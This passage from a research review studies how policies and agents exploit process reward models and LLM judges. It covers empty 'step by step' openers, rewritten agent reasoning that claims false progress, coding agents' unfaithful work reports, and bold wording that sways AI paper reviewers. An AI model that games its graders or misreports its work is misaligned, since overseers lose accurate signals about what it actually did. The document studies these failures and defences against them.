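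Even this control wouldn't rule out the possibility that the 0.169 partly reflects accidents of wording unrelated to signs of careful thought. Training had favoured the policy's wording because it scored well, so almost any change to it is likely to lower the score. The experiment doesn't identify which phrases mattered, so the 43% doesn't measure credit for reasoning markers.

The other 57% does not measure better reasoning either. Tiwari and colleagues call it a content component because it survived rewording, but accuracy on the training problems remained near zero. This component could come from mathematics that looks relevant but is wrong, or from features that rewording usually keeps, such as a longer solution or a confident final answer.

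The figure comes from one small policy, one small PRM and two years of contest problems. A stronger policy could gain some of its reward by solving more problems, which would change the share. The PRM matters too, because a separate search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions worked much better against the smallest PRM than against the two larger ones.

### Why wording can matter only after training

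The Skywork results seem to conflict, since rewording lowered the score by 0.02 on finished benchmark solutions and by 0.169 on the trained policy's solutions. Part of the difference may come from the models, because the benchmark test used the 7B version and the training run used the 1.5B version, but the same PRM could produce both results.

The test on benchmark solutions measures the average effect of rewording, but training favours the highest-scoring wordings. For rephrased solutions, the standard deviation of Skywork's score changes was 0.05. Suppose a policy writes the same solution in eight ways, and the scores are normally distributed with that standard deviation. The best of the eight would typically score about 0.07 above the average, and GRPO would give it an advantage of about 1.4 even though its mathematics is no better. The policy would then become more likely to use that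 wording, and the next round of training would start from the updated policy.

Over many rounds, the policy's text can drift away from the kind of solutions the PRM learned to score. GPT-4o's rewordings stay close to ordinary mathematical prose, so they don't test how the PRM scores text that has drifted. They also leave every solution complete, so they could not have revealed that a single opening sentence earns full reward.

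A further test could connect the two experiments by taking the phrases that became more common during the policy's training and inserting them into ordinary solutions, with neutral text of equal length as a control. If scores rose only with the policy's phrases, the PRM would be giving them credit even in ordinary solutions. If scores didn't rise, the effect would depend on the unusual text around the phrases.

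### Other scoring rules and stronger PRMs

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards for later steps, and with a process reward model (PRM) this favours responses with many safe steps. Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solution steps, and used it as the reward for policies from the Qwen2.5 family. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed by its 25th step.

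The policy had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. In one example, it had to calculate a sum of three trigonometric terms. It began with "Let's break down the problem step by step" and wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use, ending with an instruction to add up the results, but it never calculated the value. The appearance of reasoning earned reward here because the PRM gave high scores to planning steps and lower scores to calculations with mistakes.

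Cheng and colleagues then weighted the scores so that the lowest one dominated. With this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only the final answer counted. These results use the best saved version of each policy. At step 270, the policy trained on PRM scores alone began to exploit the PRM too, giving empty or irrelevant responses. PRM scores can therefore improve a capable policy for a while before it starts exploiting them.

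The labels used to train a PRM also affect what a policy exploits. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. They trained another on the same solutions without the labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step was right. All the policies trained against the first PRM collapsed into empty or very short responses, which earned a reward of about 0.65. Two policies specialised in mathematics completed training against the second PRM with no sign of reward hacking.

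A general-purpose policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did exploit the second PRM after about 100 training steps, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked about an inequality, for example, it said it would start by isolating the absolute value term, then repeated the inequality. Six such published responses received rewards between 0.94 and 0.99. Unlike "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", they contain a little real mathematics, but they give no answer.

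To find the cause, the researchers trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method on labels that the second PRM had produced. The policy no longer collapsed into empty responses, but it put a complete solution into a single long step. Since the first PRM was trained by the same method, the new labels probably explain why the empty responses disappeared.

Other work has tried to make PRMs accept fewer wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the Qwen PRM accepted 69% of wrong steps on PRMBench, a benchmark of faulty reasoning. They partly blame the training data, since 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct although only 14% of the full solutions are. They retrained the Qwen PRM on pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. To get more pairs, they also used later steps as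 wrong continuations, such as the final root of an equation given before the work that leads to it.

The retrained PRM accepted 47% of wrong steps and rejected 13% of correct steps, up from 4%. Agrawal and colleagues then used each version to train a 1.5B policy with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen PRM | Retrained PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
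| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The retrained PRM produced a clearly better policy on grade-school problems, but the differences elsewhere were smaller or reversed. The comparison omits the untrained policy's results, so it doesn't show whether training with either PRM improved the policy.

Better detection of wrong steps wouldn't necessarily prevent a collapse into openers. At the start of a solution, "let's solve this problem step by step" is an acceptable next step, and the pairs that Agrawal and colleagues used don't train a PRM to reject it. It becomes a fault only when the response ends there. To catch it, the grader would need to detect that the response is over and check whether it contains an answer. An outcome reward does this, and a later section covers how to combine one with step scores.

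## Agents whose written reasoning was changed but not their actions

A process reward model receives only the text of a solution. When a language model acts as an agent, clicking, typing and opening pages to carry out a task, a judge can also receive a record of what it did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether written reasoning can still mislead a judge with this extra evidence. The researchers gave judges a web agent's screenshots, its actions and the chain of thought behind each action, and rewrote only the chain of thought.

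### The same run with different reasoning

In the paper's opening case study, both the agent's words and its actions could change. The researchers ran an agent built on Browser Use, a tool for automating web browsers, with its standard instructions and with instructions to write in confident, expert language. True success was nearly equal in the two conditions, but judged success exceeded it by 19.6 points with the standard instructions and 22.9 points with the confident ones.

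These gaps don't measure the effect of tone alone. An agent with different instructions may click on different things, so the judges saw different runs as well as different wording. The confident version also told the agent to present anything unexpected as a minor issue, which changes what the agent reports. Judges also accept many failed runs even when the agent writes in its usual style.

The main experiment avoids the problem by using 800 finished runs on 659 tasks. It tests nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in failed runs, one step at a time. Every click, screenshot and final answer stayed the same, so the rewritten runs were still failures. If a judge rejected the original and accepted the rewritten version, the new text had caused the error.

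This holds only if the runs failed. For 300 of them, the researchers used outcomes from an existing benchmark. GPT-5 labelled the other 500, and its labels matched those of a human annotator on a sample of 50 tasks. The published scores imply that this sample contained at most four successes, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises success. Wrong labels could distort a judge's false positive rate, but they can't cause its verdict to change after a rewrite.

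With the original reasoning, the false positive rate ranged from 6% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 42% for Pixtral-12B, a small open model from Mistral. Those rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs failed.

### Careful manner and false content

The researchers rewrote the reasoning in five ways. Two were meant to change only its style, and in these the rewriting model had to avoid any claim that the actions and screenshots didn't support. The other three changed what the reasoning said about the run, the website or the task. The table gives the average share of correct failure verdicts that changed to success, as reported in an appendix to the paper.

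| Rewrite | What the new reasoning does | Verdicts changed to success |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reflection | Pauses, deliberates and explains each step at length | 15.9% |
| Confident style | Sounds assured and in control | 21.1% |
| False progress | Reports completed steps that never happened | 34.3% |
| Blaming the website | Attributes trouble to slow pages or a confusing layout | 20.0% |
| Reinterpreting the task | Treats what the agent did as a version of what the user wanted | 22.9% |

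Careful reflection had the smallest effect of the five, less than half that of false progress. False progress raised two judges' false positive rates by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 5 to 10 points for confident style. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 29% to 56%, a relative increase of 94%. The "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract is also a relative figure.

In one published example of false progress, a user wanted a hotel package in the Japanese resort of Beppu from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, identified the wrong date and marked the run as a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected 30 March, the same judge accepted the run, although the record available to it still showed the click on 31 March.

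In one example, the user asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in a San Francisco neighbourhood in 2021. The agent found a $1.08 billion sale, recognised that the building was an office complex rather than an apartment, and never found the right price. Claude Sonnet 4 first marked this as a failure. After the reasoning was rewritten in a confident style, the model praised the agent for identifying "a crucial distinction" and accepted the run. The distinction was true, but the original reasoning had included it too and had not earned a pass without the confident tone.

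In this setting, judges were misled mainly by believing false statements about what the agent had achieved, and much less by signs of deliberation. No other change to the reasoning clearly stood out. A confident style changed slightly more verdicts than blaming the website, even though the blame could include invented obstacles, so the results don't support a general rule that false content does more harm than style.

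Even the 15.9% may overstate the credit for reflection, because the careful rewrites were longer than the originals and the researchers didn't compare them with a neutral rewording. The measure also ignores verdicts that changed from success to failure. In one test of false progress, GPT-4o changed 33% of its correct failure verdicts to success, but the figures imply that it also corrected about a third of its earlier false positives.

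The five kinds of rewrite weren't perfectly separate either. The rewriting model received the same sample output for all of them, and that sample began with a statement about thinking step by step, so some of the false progress rewrites may also have contained reasoning markers.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) includes the kind of control missing here. Its 14 judges, which read both text and images, graded wrong answers with and without an explanation. A plain explanation lowered their rejection rate by 12.7 points, a step-by-step one by 13.8 and a deliberately persuasive one by 12.5. The step-by-step explanation therefore lowered the rate by only about a point more than the plain one.

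The same study tested empty explanations, which gave no support for the answer. A judge accepted 10% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with an empty explanation, and 36% to 39% when they came with a plausible one. The tasks differ from web browsing, so the 10% can't simply be subtracted from the 15.9% for reflection, but it suggests that a good part of such a figure can arise without any persuasive content. Two recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given any of the three plausible explanations.

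### Effort as a sign of quality

Some judges mistook effort for completion, which the researchers list as a recurring error. In one run, the user wanted a list of cruises through the Suez Canal with their durations, and the agent found none. The rewritten reasoning described the agent's wandering between pages as "a systematic and exhaustive review", and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict to success, citing the agent's thoroughness.

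People may make a similar mistake. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Kruger and colleagues showed people the same poem, paintings and medieval arms and armour, but varied how much effort had supposedly gone into them. They proposed that people use effort as a clue to quality. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues repeated the experiments with the poem and the paintings in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023). The result for the paintings held up, but the result for the poem failed to replicate in one sample and was mixed in a revised attempt.

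The analogy is also loose. The quality of a painting is partly a matter of taste, so effort might be a reasonable clue when a viewer has little else to go on. But the judge could check the record to see whether an agent had in fact listed the cruise durations.

### What the screenshots contribute

Careful reflection might have had a fairly small effect because the judges had screenshots. If the last screenshot shows an empty search page, a judge can see that the agent failed and doesn't need to infer the quality of the work from the tone. A judge grading an essay on the causes of the First World War has only the essay and its own knowledge, so signs of careful thought could count for more.

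Judges do use screenshots. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two judges, based on Codex and Claude, reviewed runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's. It also reduced the number of successes that the judges found the benchmarks had wrongly rejected, from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

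But a judge can believe a false statement over the evidence. *Gaming the Judge* also replaced the screenshots with written captions, in case GPT-4o was bad at reading images. False claims of progress then raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 27.3 with screenshots. The captions reduced the effect, but GPT-4o still accepted many false claims when the evidence was in plain text.

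A judge that can investigate for itself may do no better. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent completed a text-editing task correctly, but the judge received a false note that an expert had judged the run a failure. The judge inspected the files and ran a command that confirmed the agent had worked in the right folder. It then speculated that the real check might use a different folder and marked the run as failed. The bare endorsements placed between two answers had a similar effect.

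None of this directly tests whether screenshots reduce the credit for reasoning markers. The caption test used false progress rather than careful reflection, and it replaced the visual evidence instead of removing it. A better test would submit the careful rewrites with and without screenshots, alongside neutral rewrites of equal length. If the careful versions gained more than the neutral ones only when the screenshots were missing, that would show that screenshots keep the judge from giving credit for reasoning markers.

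### False reports from ordinary agents

A model instructed to mislead produced the rewrites, but agents also make false claims without such instructions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% overstated success. For example, one agent reported that it had fixed a database, although its code was discarding every instruction to create the tables.

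Training can also encourage such claims. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how software tools respond to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. These assurances are closer to false claims of progress than to a display of careful thought.

An agent's ordinary account of its work doesn't always affect a judge's verdict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had judges assess code changes from 21 agent configurations on 100 software issues. The judges saw the code alone, the code with the agent's own final message, or the code with the same agent's message about a different issue. Compared with the unrelated message, the agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.2, +0.2 and +0.7 percentage points for three judges, and none of the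 differences was statistically significant. The true effect could still be an increase, but of at most about 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge.

Two differences may explain why this result is much weaker than the one for web agents. The agents wrote their messages during normal work, and nobody rewrote them to claim false progress. The judges could also see the finished code, whereas a judge of a web agent has to work out what happened from a long series of clicks. Submitting a code change already implies that the agent thinks it works, so a message saying so may add little.

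### Warnings and rubrics

The researchers tried two defences against false progress. One was a warning to the judge to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The other was WebJudge, a published method in which the judge first lists what the task requires and then checks the run against that list. The table shows how much each defence changed the rise in the false positive rate caused by false progress, in percentage points. A negative number means a smaller rise.

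| Judge | Warning | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −1.1 | −4.7 |
| o4-mini | −4.4 | −5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| GPT-4o | −9.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6.4 | −4.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | −7.5 | +3.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | −3.9 | −12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −10.6 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −7.5 | −6.4 |

The warning helped every judge, by six points on average. It reduced the damage from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to about 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The rubric helped seven of the nine judges. It may have helped some judges less because a list of requirements doesn't stop a judge from accepting the agent's claim that it has met them. A later section covers graders designed to check claims against evidence.

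According to the paper, strongly warning judges and removing the reasoning reduced the share of misled verdicts by up to 30% to 40%, but both defences also lowered recall, the share of real successes that a judge accepts, by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that such measures mostly make judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from fake.

The warning can cause more errors than it prevents. For GPT-4o, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 9.2 points, which means 33 fewer false acceptances among 360 failed runs. A 10-point loss in recall means 44 more false rejections among 440 successful runs. The warning could still be worthwhile in training, because a policy can learn to exploit false acceptances, while false rejections mainly slow its learning.

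Taking a majority of 32 verdicts instead of 4 helped more against changes in style than against false content. For GPT-4o, it reduced the relative increase in false positives from 23% to 15% for confident style, but only from 93% to 84% for false progress. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced the increase from 23% to 12% for confident style and from 36% to 22% for false progress.

If a judge doesn't see the chain of thought, an agent can't mislead it by embellishing that reasoning, but the judge also loses information that helps it understand what the agent was doing. In the published comparison, removing the chain of thought lowered recall for all six judges, by 14 points for o4-mini and by 3 to 6 points for the other five. The share of success verdicts that were correct hardly improved, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it rose by 5 points.

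## Bold and cautious wording in research papers

An AI reviewer of a research paper usually has only the authors' text to judge from, unlike a judge of web agents. Many recent papers use "rather than" to avoid making a stronger claim, and a single hedging word such as "may" weakens a claim.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether bold or cautious wording earns more credit. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, with 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed the authors' names. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote each paper in both directions along six dimensions, starting from the original each time.

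Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) rated the originals and the rewrites, each using a standard and a strict prompt. These ratings and some further experiments produced 42,396 valid reviews. The table gives the average change in overall rating from the original paper.

| Dimension | Positive version | Change | Negative version | Change | Gap |
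|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses favourable comparisons | +0.29 | Presents results with more reserve | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | States claims assertively | +0.19 | Qualifies claims | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope | Describes findings broadly | +0.14 | Ties findings to the tested settings | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Lists them early and often | +0.19 | Blends them into the narrative | +0.05 | 0.14 |
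| Technical register | Formal | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Complex | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Cautious wording about evidence, novelty or scope lowered the rating, while complex vocabulary made almost no difference. The reviewers therefore did not reward everything that sounds scholarly.

Reviewers could give only ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. An average loss of 0.35 could mean that about one review in six fell from 5 to 3 and the rest stayed the same. Ratings of 6 or higher count as at least a weak acceptance. The share of these ratings was higher for the positive version than for the negative one, by 13 percentage points on evidence, 12 on novelty and 9 on scope.

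### Why the papers needed rewriting in both directions

Having a language model rewrite a paper can change its score, regardless of the change the model was asked to make. For example, listing the contributions prominently raised ratings by 0.19 points, but making them less prominent also raised ratings slightly. Testing only the prominent version would have made the whole gain look like an effect of prominence.

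The original rating also matters. Under the standard prompt, stronger framing of the evidence raised ratings that started between 1 and 3 by 1.05 points, but lowered those that started between 8 and 10 by 0.19. Some of this is regression to the mean, since a very low rating is partly bad luck and the next review of a similar text will tend to be higher. The positive and negative versions share the same original, so comparing them with each other cancels out this effect.

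Under the standard prompt, Sonnet 5 gave GPT-5.5's rewrites lower ratings than the originals in both directions on evidence, by 0.31 for the stronger framing and 0.44 for the weaker one. Testing only the stronger framing would have suggested that Sonnet 5 penalizes it, but Sonnet 5 rated the stronger version higher than the weaker one.

The effects of the individual changes were not additive. When Opus 4.8 applied all six positive changes together, its versions gained 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one, while GPT-5.5's gained less than 0.05 under either. A second round of rewriting raised Opus 4.8's gains to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added little. The reviewers hardly agreed on which papers gained most from rewriting.

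### How far the content stayed the same

Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the methods, reported values and findings, but did not require each sentence to keep its meaning. A program then checked that citations, labels, equations, code and links to figures were intact. It could not check whether a sentence still made the same claim. The researchers inspected the anonymised originals by hand, but they do not describe doing the same for the rewrites.

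The rewriting instructions could lead to changes in meaning. Those for the cautious novelty rewrite included adding qualifiers and "softer claim verbs", so the rewritten paper could claim less than the original, and a reviewer might reasonably rate its contribution as smaller. Those for the positive evidence rewrite included making it clearer which methods, baselines and metrics the paper compared, so some of the 0.59-point gap on evidence may be deserved.

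Clearer writing is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. Reviewers also rated soundness, presentation and contribution separately, and with most reviewers, changes in the overall rating tracked changes in soundness and contribution more closely than changes in presentation. The new wording therefore seems to have affected their assessment of the science.

The strict prompt instructed reviewers not to reward "polished writing, confident framing, or strong claims" without technical support. It lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93, but the gap between bold and cautious versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points on evidence and from 0.47 to 0.61 on novelty, and hardly changed on scope. Like the warnings given to judges of web agents, the instruction made the reviewers stricter but not much better at ignoring the framing.

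### Hedges in short answers

Rewriting a whole paper changes hundreds of sentences. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o add one phrase to a short answer, either a confident one such as "I am certain" or a hedge such as "I'm not sure". They drew the phrases from the 20 most common of each kind in language models' output.

In the first test, a judge saw a factual question, a reference answer and one answer to grade as correct or incorrect. In the second, it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an instruction, without a reference answer. The table shows the share of GPT-4's correct answers that the judges accepted in the first test and how often they chose the correct answer in the second.

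| Judge | Accepted: no phrase | Accepted: confident phrase | Accepted: hedge | Chosen: no hedges | Chosen: only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

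Every judge marked down correct answers that contained a hedge. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception, but that judge's columns for correct and incorrect answers appear to be swapped in the main table. The figures above follow the paper's separate results for each question set, which show a loss of about three points for GPT-4-turbo.

Hedges also made most judges reject more of the wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 89% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they contained hedges, up from 82%, and Llama-3-8B rejected 87%, up from 47%. The hedges thus made these judges more likely to reject answers in general, whether right or wrong.

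Confident phrases did not help either, and often lowered scores by a few points. An answer with no added phrase is already an unqualified assertion, so adding "I am certain" describes the writer without making the claim any stronger. This result is therefore consistent with the gains from assertive wording in research papers.

The hedges include "I don't know", "seems unlikely" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which together make up about a fifth of the hedges by frequency. A judge could fairly read some of these as withdrawing the answer. The researchers also asked people to grade 100 of the answers to factual questions. A different group of three graded each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% with no phrase, 87.3% with a confident phrase and 87.0% with a hedge. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people who have the reference can ignore such phrases.

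A judge that has no reference and can't verify the answers could reasonably prefer one stated without doubt, because a writer who admits doubt may be more likely to be wrong. In this experiment, however, a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong, because the researchers added hedges regardless of whether an answer was correct. When both answers had a hedge, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.1% of the time, almost as often as when neither did.

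The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, they won 22.8% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried two remedies with Llama-3-70B as the judge: warning it that expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving", and having it write out its reasoning before the verdict. They report that both made the judge more robust. When it chose between two answers, the loss from hedging the correct one shrank from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with written reasoning. But for GPT-4's correct answers to factual questions, the loss grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with written reasoning.

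All five of these judges date from 2023 or 2024. The AI reviewers that Li and colleagues tested are newer, and their responses to caution varied widely. Under the standard prompt, cautious novelty claims lowered a paper's score by less than 0.1 points with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and by nearly 0.5 with Sonnet 5. A newer judge can therefore still penalise caution, though Li and colleagues rewrote whole papers, so their study does not directly repeat the test with short answers.

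### Widening a claim and committing to it

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same judges for both invariance to harmless rewording and sensitivity to changes in substance.

The sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin" comes from a study of one river basin. A writer can overstate it in two ways.

- Widening the claim: "The method may improve performance in all basins." The sentence now covers more cases, but it is no more certain about any of them.
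- Committing to it harder: "The method improves performance in this basin." The sentence covers the same case, but the doubt has gone.

The researchers had one language model make small edits to scientific sentences and another check the edits. Some edits widened the claim, some stated it more firmly, and others changed only the format, word order or formality. Three people then compared the versions without knowing which was the original. An edit counted as a change of substance only if most of them agreed the new version claimed more than the evidence supported. This left 246 changes of substance and 96 harmless rewordings.

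Seven judges graded how well the sentences matched their evidence. A judge that changed its verdict at random would look sensitive to changes of substance, so Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept each judge's verdict the same for at least 90% of harmless rewordings. The judges then kept their verdict for 94.5% of harmless rewordings on average but changed it for only 31.9% of changes of substance.

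Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, detecting 56% of the changes of substance, while Llama 4 Scout detected only 9%. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. The next table gives the average results for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Kind | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Widens | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Widens | 44.5% |
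| Remove a condition | Commits harder | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Widens | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Widens | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Commits harder | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Commits harder | 21.0% |
| Reword without changing the claim | Harmless | 5.5% |

On average, the judges detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that stated it with more certainty. All seven judges detected a larger share of the widening edits, though the difference was close to zero for Llama 4 Scout.

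Edit size doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of edit typically changed the length by about 5%. One plausible reason, though the experiment doesn't establish it, is that a judge can compare "all basins" directly with the single basin in the evidence. But to notice that "may" is missing, the judge has to work out how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

The results for removed conditions fit this explanation. The researchers class these edits as stronger commitment, but deleting "in dry years" also makes a claim cover more years. The judges noticed these edits more often than edits that widened the population. After seeing the results, the researchers tried grouping the edits by whether they changed an explicit statement of scope or a word of certainty or degree. The new grouping accounted for 50% of the variation among the seven kinds of edit, compared with 40% for the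 original, but seven kinds are too few to establish which grouping is better.

The paper's abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement. This is still a prediction, because the results section lists that experiment as not yet measured.

### What agreement with a test set can show

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with the labels in a test set. Chen and colleagues asked how many of those labels a program could predict without understanding the answers. They trained three simple classifiers, none of which received the question or any evidence. The first received only the length of an answer, the second received counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedges, and the third received short strings of characters.

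Guessing would pick the preferred answer in a pair 50% of the time. The best classifier picked it 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. The paper reports a range of 55% to 67% for five public datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of individual answers and no figure for pairs.

RewardBench's developers tried to remove the effect of length by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones. They overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, where the classifiers did worst, presents each pair in several styles, which makes style a weaker clue to the preferred answer.

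A judge that agrees with 67% of the votes in MT-Bench does no better than a classifier that understands neither the question nor the answer, so this agreement is no evidence that the judge follows an argument. Agreement of 85% would be better evidence, because the judge must be using something that such classifiers miss. It still would not show that the judge notices a missing hedge, since few pairs in an ordinary test set differ only by a hedge. Qwen2.5-72B likewise agreed well with human labels even though it accepted most empty responses.

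The labels may still be right despite the classifiers' success. Voters may have preferred longer answers because they were better. Short strings of characters can also reveal some of an answer's vocabulary, so the third classifier had some information about content.

### From one word to a whole paper

The AI reviewers preferred bold papers to cautious ones, yet the judges of single sentences missed about four out of five removed hedges. These results are compatible, partly because the edits differ so much in size. Rewriting a whole paper can remove hundreds of hedges and change how the authors describe every result. If each change has a slight effect, one may be too weak to alter a verdict, while hundreds in the same direction may be enough.

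The studies also measured different things. An average over thousands of reviews can show a shift of 0.3 points even if most individual ratings stay the same. Chen and colleagues counted only changes large enough to pass a cut-off. Li and colleagues also applied a cut-off, at a rating of 6. Even with complete rewrites, the share of papers above it differed by no more than 13 percentage points between the bold and cautious versions on any dimension.

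In the test with short answers, a single phrase had an effect because it made up much of the text and expressed doubt about the answer itself. "I'm not sure, but the answer is 53" is easier to notice than a missing "may" in a long sentence.

The judges were also answering different questions. The AI reviewers rated a paper's overall merit and gave bold claims more points. The judges of single sentences assessed overstatement and should have deducted points when a hedge was removed, but usually didn't. If one evaluator had both weaknesses, a policy trained on its scores could gain from bolder wording and seldom lose points for overstating the evidence. None of these experiments trained a policy. A direct test could remove one, ten and then a hundred hedges from the same paper, and ask the same judge each time to rate the paper's merit and separately judge whether it overstates its evidence.

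## Judges that reason before they score

A common proposal for dealing with empty reasoning markers is to have the judge reason in writing before it scores. Such a judge could look for an argument behind "the trigger, not the cause" in the bare answer about 1914, find none and lower the grade. The evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Written reasoning reduced one judge's acceptance of opening phrases but increased another's, and reasoning models changed more of their verdicts when "let me think" appeared between two answers. Neither test trained a policy against a reasoning judge.

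### Small judges with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares three small Qwen3 models, each with its thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The judges had to pick the better of two answers from RewardBench, and they received every pair in both orders. The table shows their accuracy without and with thinking.

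| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64% → 83% | 45% → 47% | 48% → 48% | 52% → 70% | 52% → 62% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86% → 93% | 47% → 60% | 72% → 72% | 66% → 87% | 68% → 78% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95% → 96% | 60% → 79% | 84% → 88% | 77% → 96% | 79% → 90% |

Thinking added about 10 points on average at every size, and 19 to 21 points on reasoning questions. The smallest judge still scored below 50% on hard chat and safety questions, though 4% to 7% of its outputs there contained no readable verdict. For the 4B judge, thinking took less than twice the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. But on safety questions, a written rubric helped the 4B judge more than thinking did (95% versus 88%).

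The researchers also tested the 4B judge for six biases. They swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, mentioned a demographic group, added an irrelevant sentence, or had another model lengthen the worse answer. On average across the six, the judge kept the same verdict 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without it. The largest gain was for lengthened answers, from 74% to 83%.

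None of the six tests inserted a reasoning marker. The length test comes closest, since markers add words, but a judge could learn to discount length and still give credit for "let me verify this". Thinking may also have made verdicts more stable by making the judge more accurate, because a judge that clearly recognises the better answer is harder to sway.

### Policies trained against both kinds of judge

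In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning judges keep their advantage when a policy trains on their scores. They used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge that defined quality throughout the experiment.

1. The reference scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions from 0 to 9.
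2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Direct judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only a number. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning and then had reinforcement learning for accurate scores.
3. Each judge's scores became the only reward for small Llama and Qwen policies, for up to 1,200 steps.
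4. The reference graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

With direct judges, the policies' rewards climbed towards the maximum of 9, but the reference's scores eventually fell. Larger direct judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

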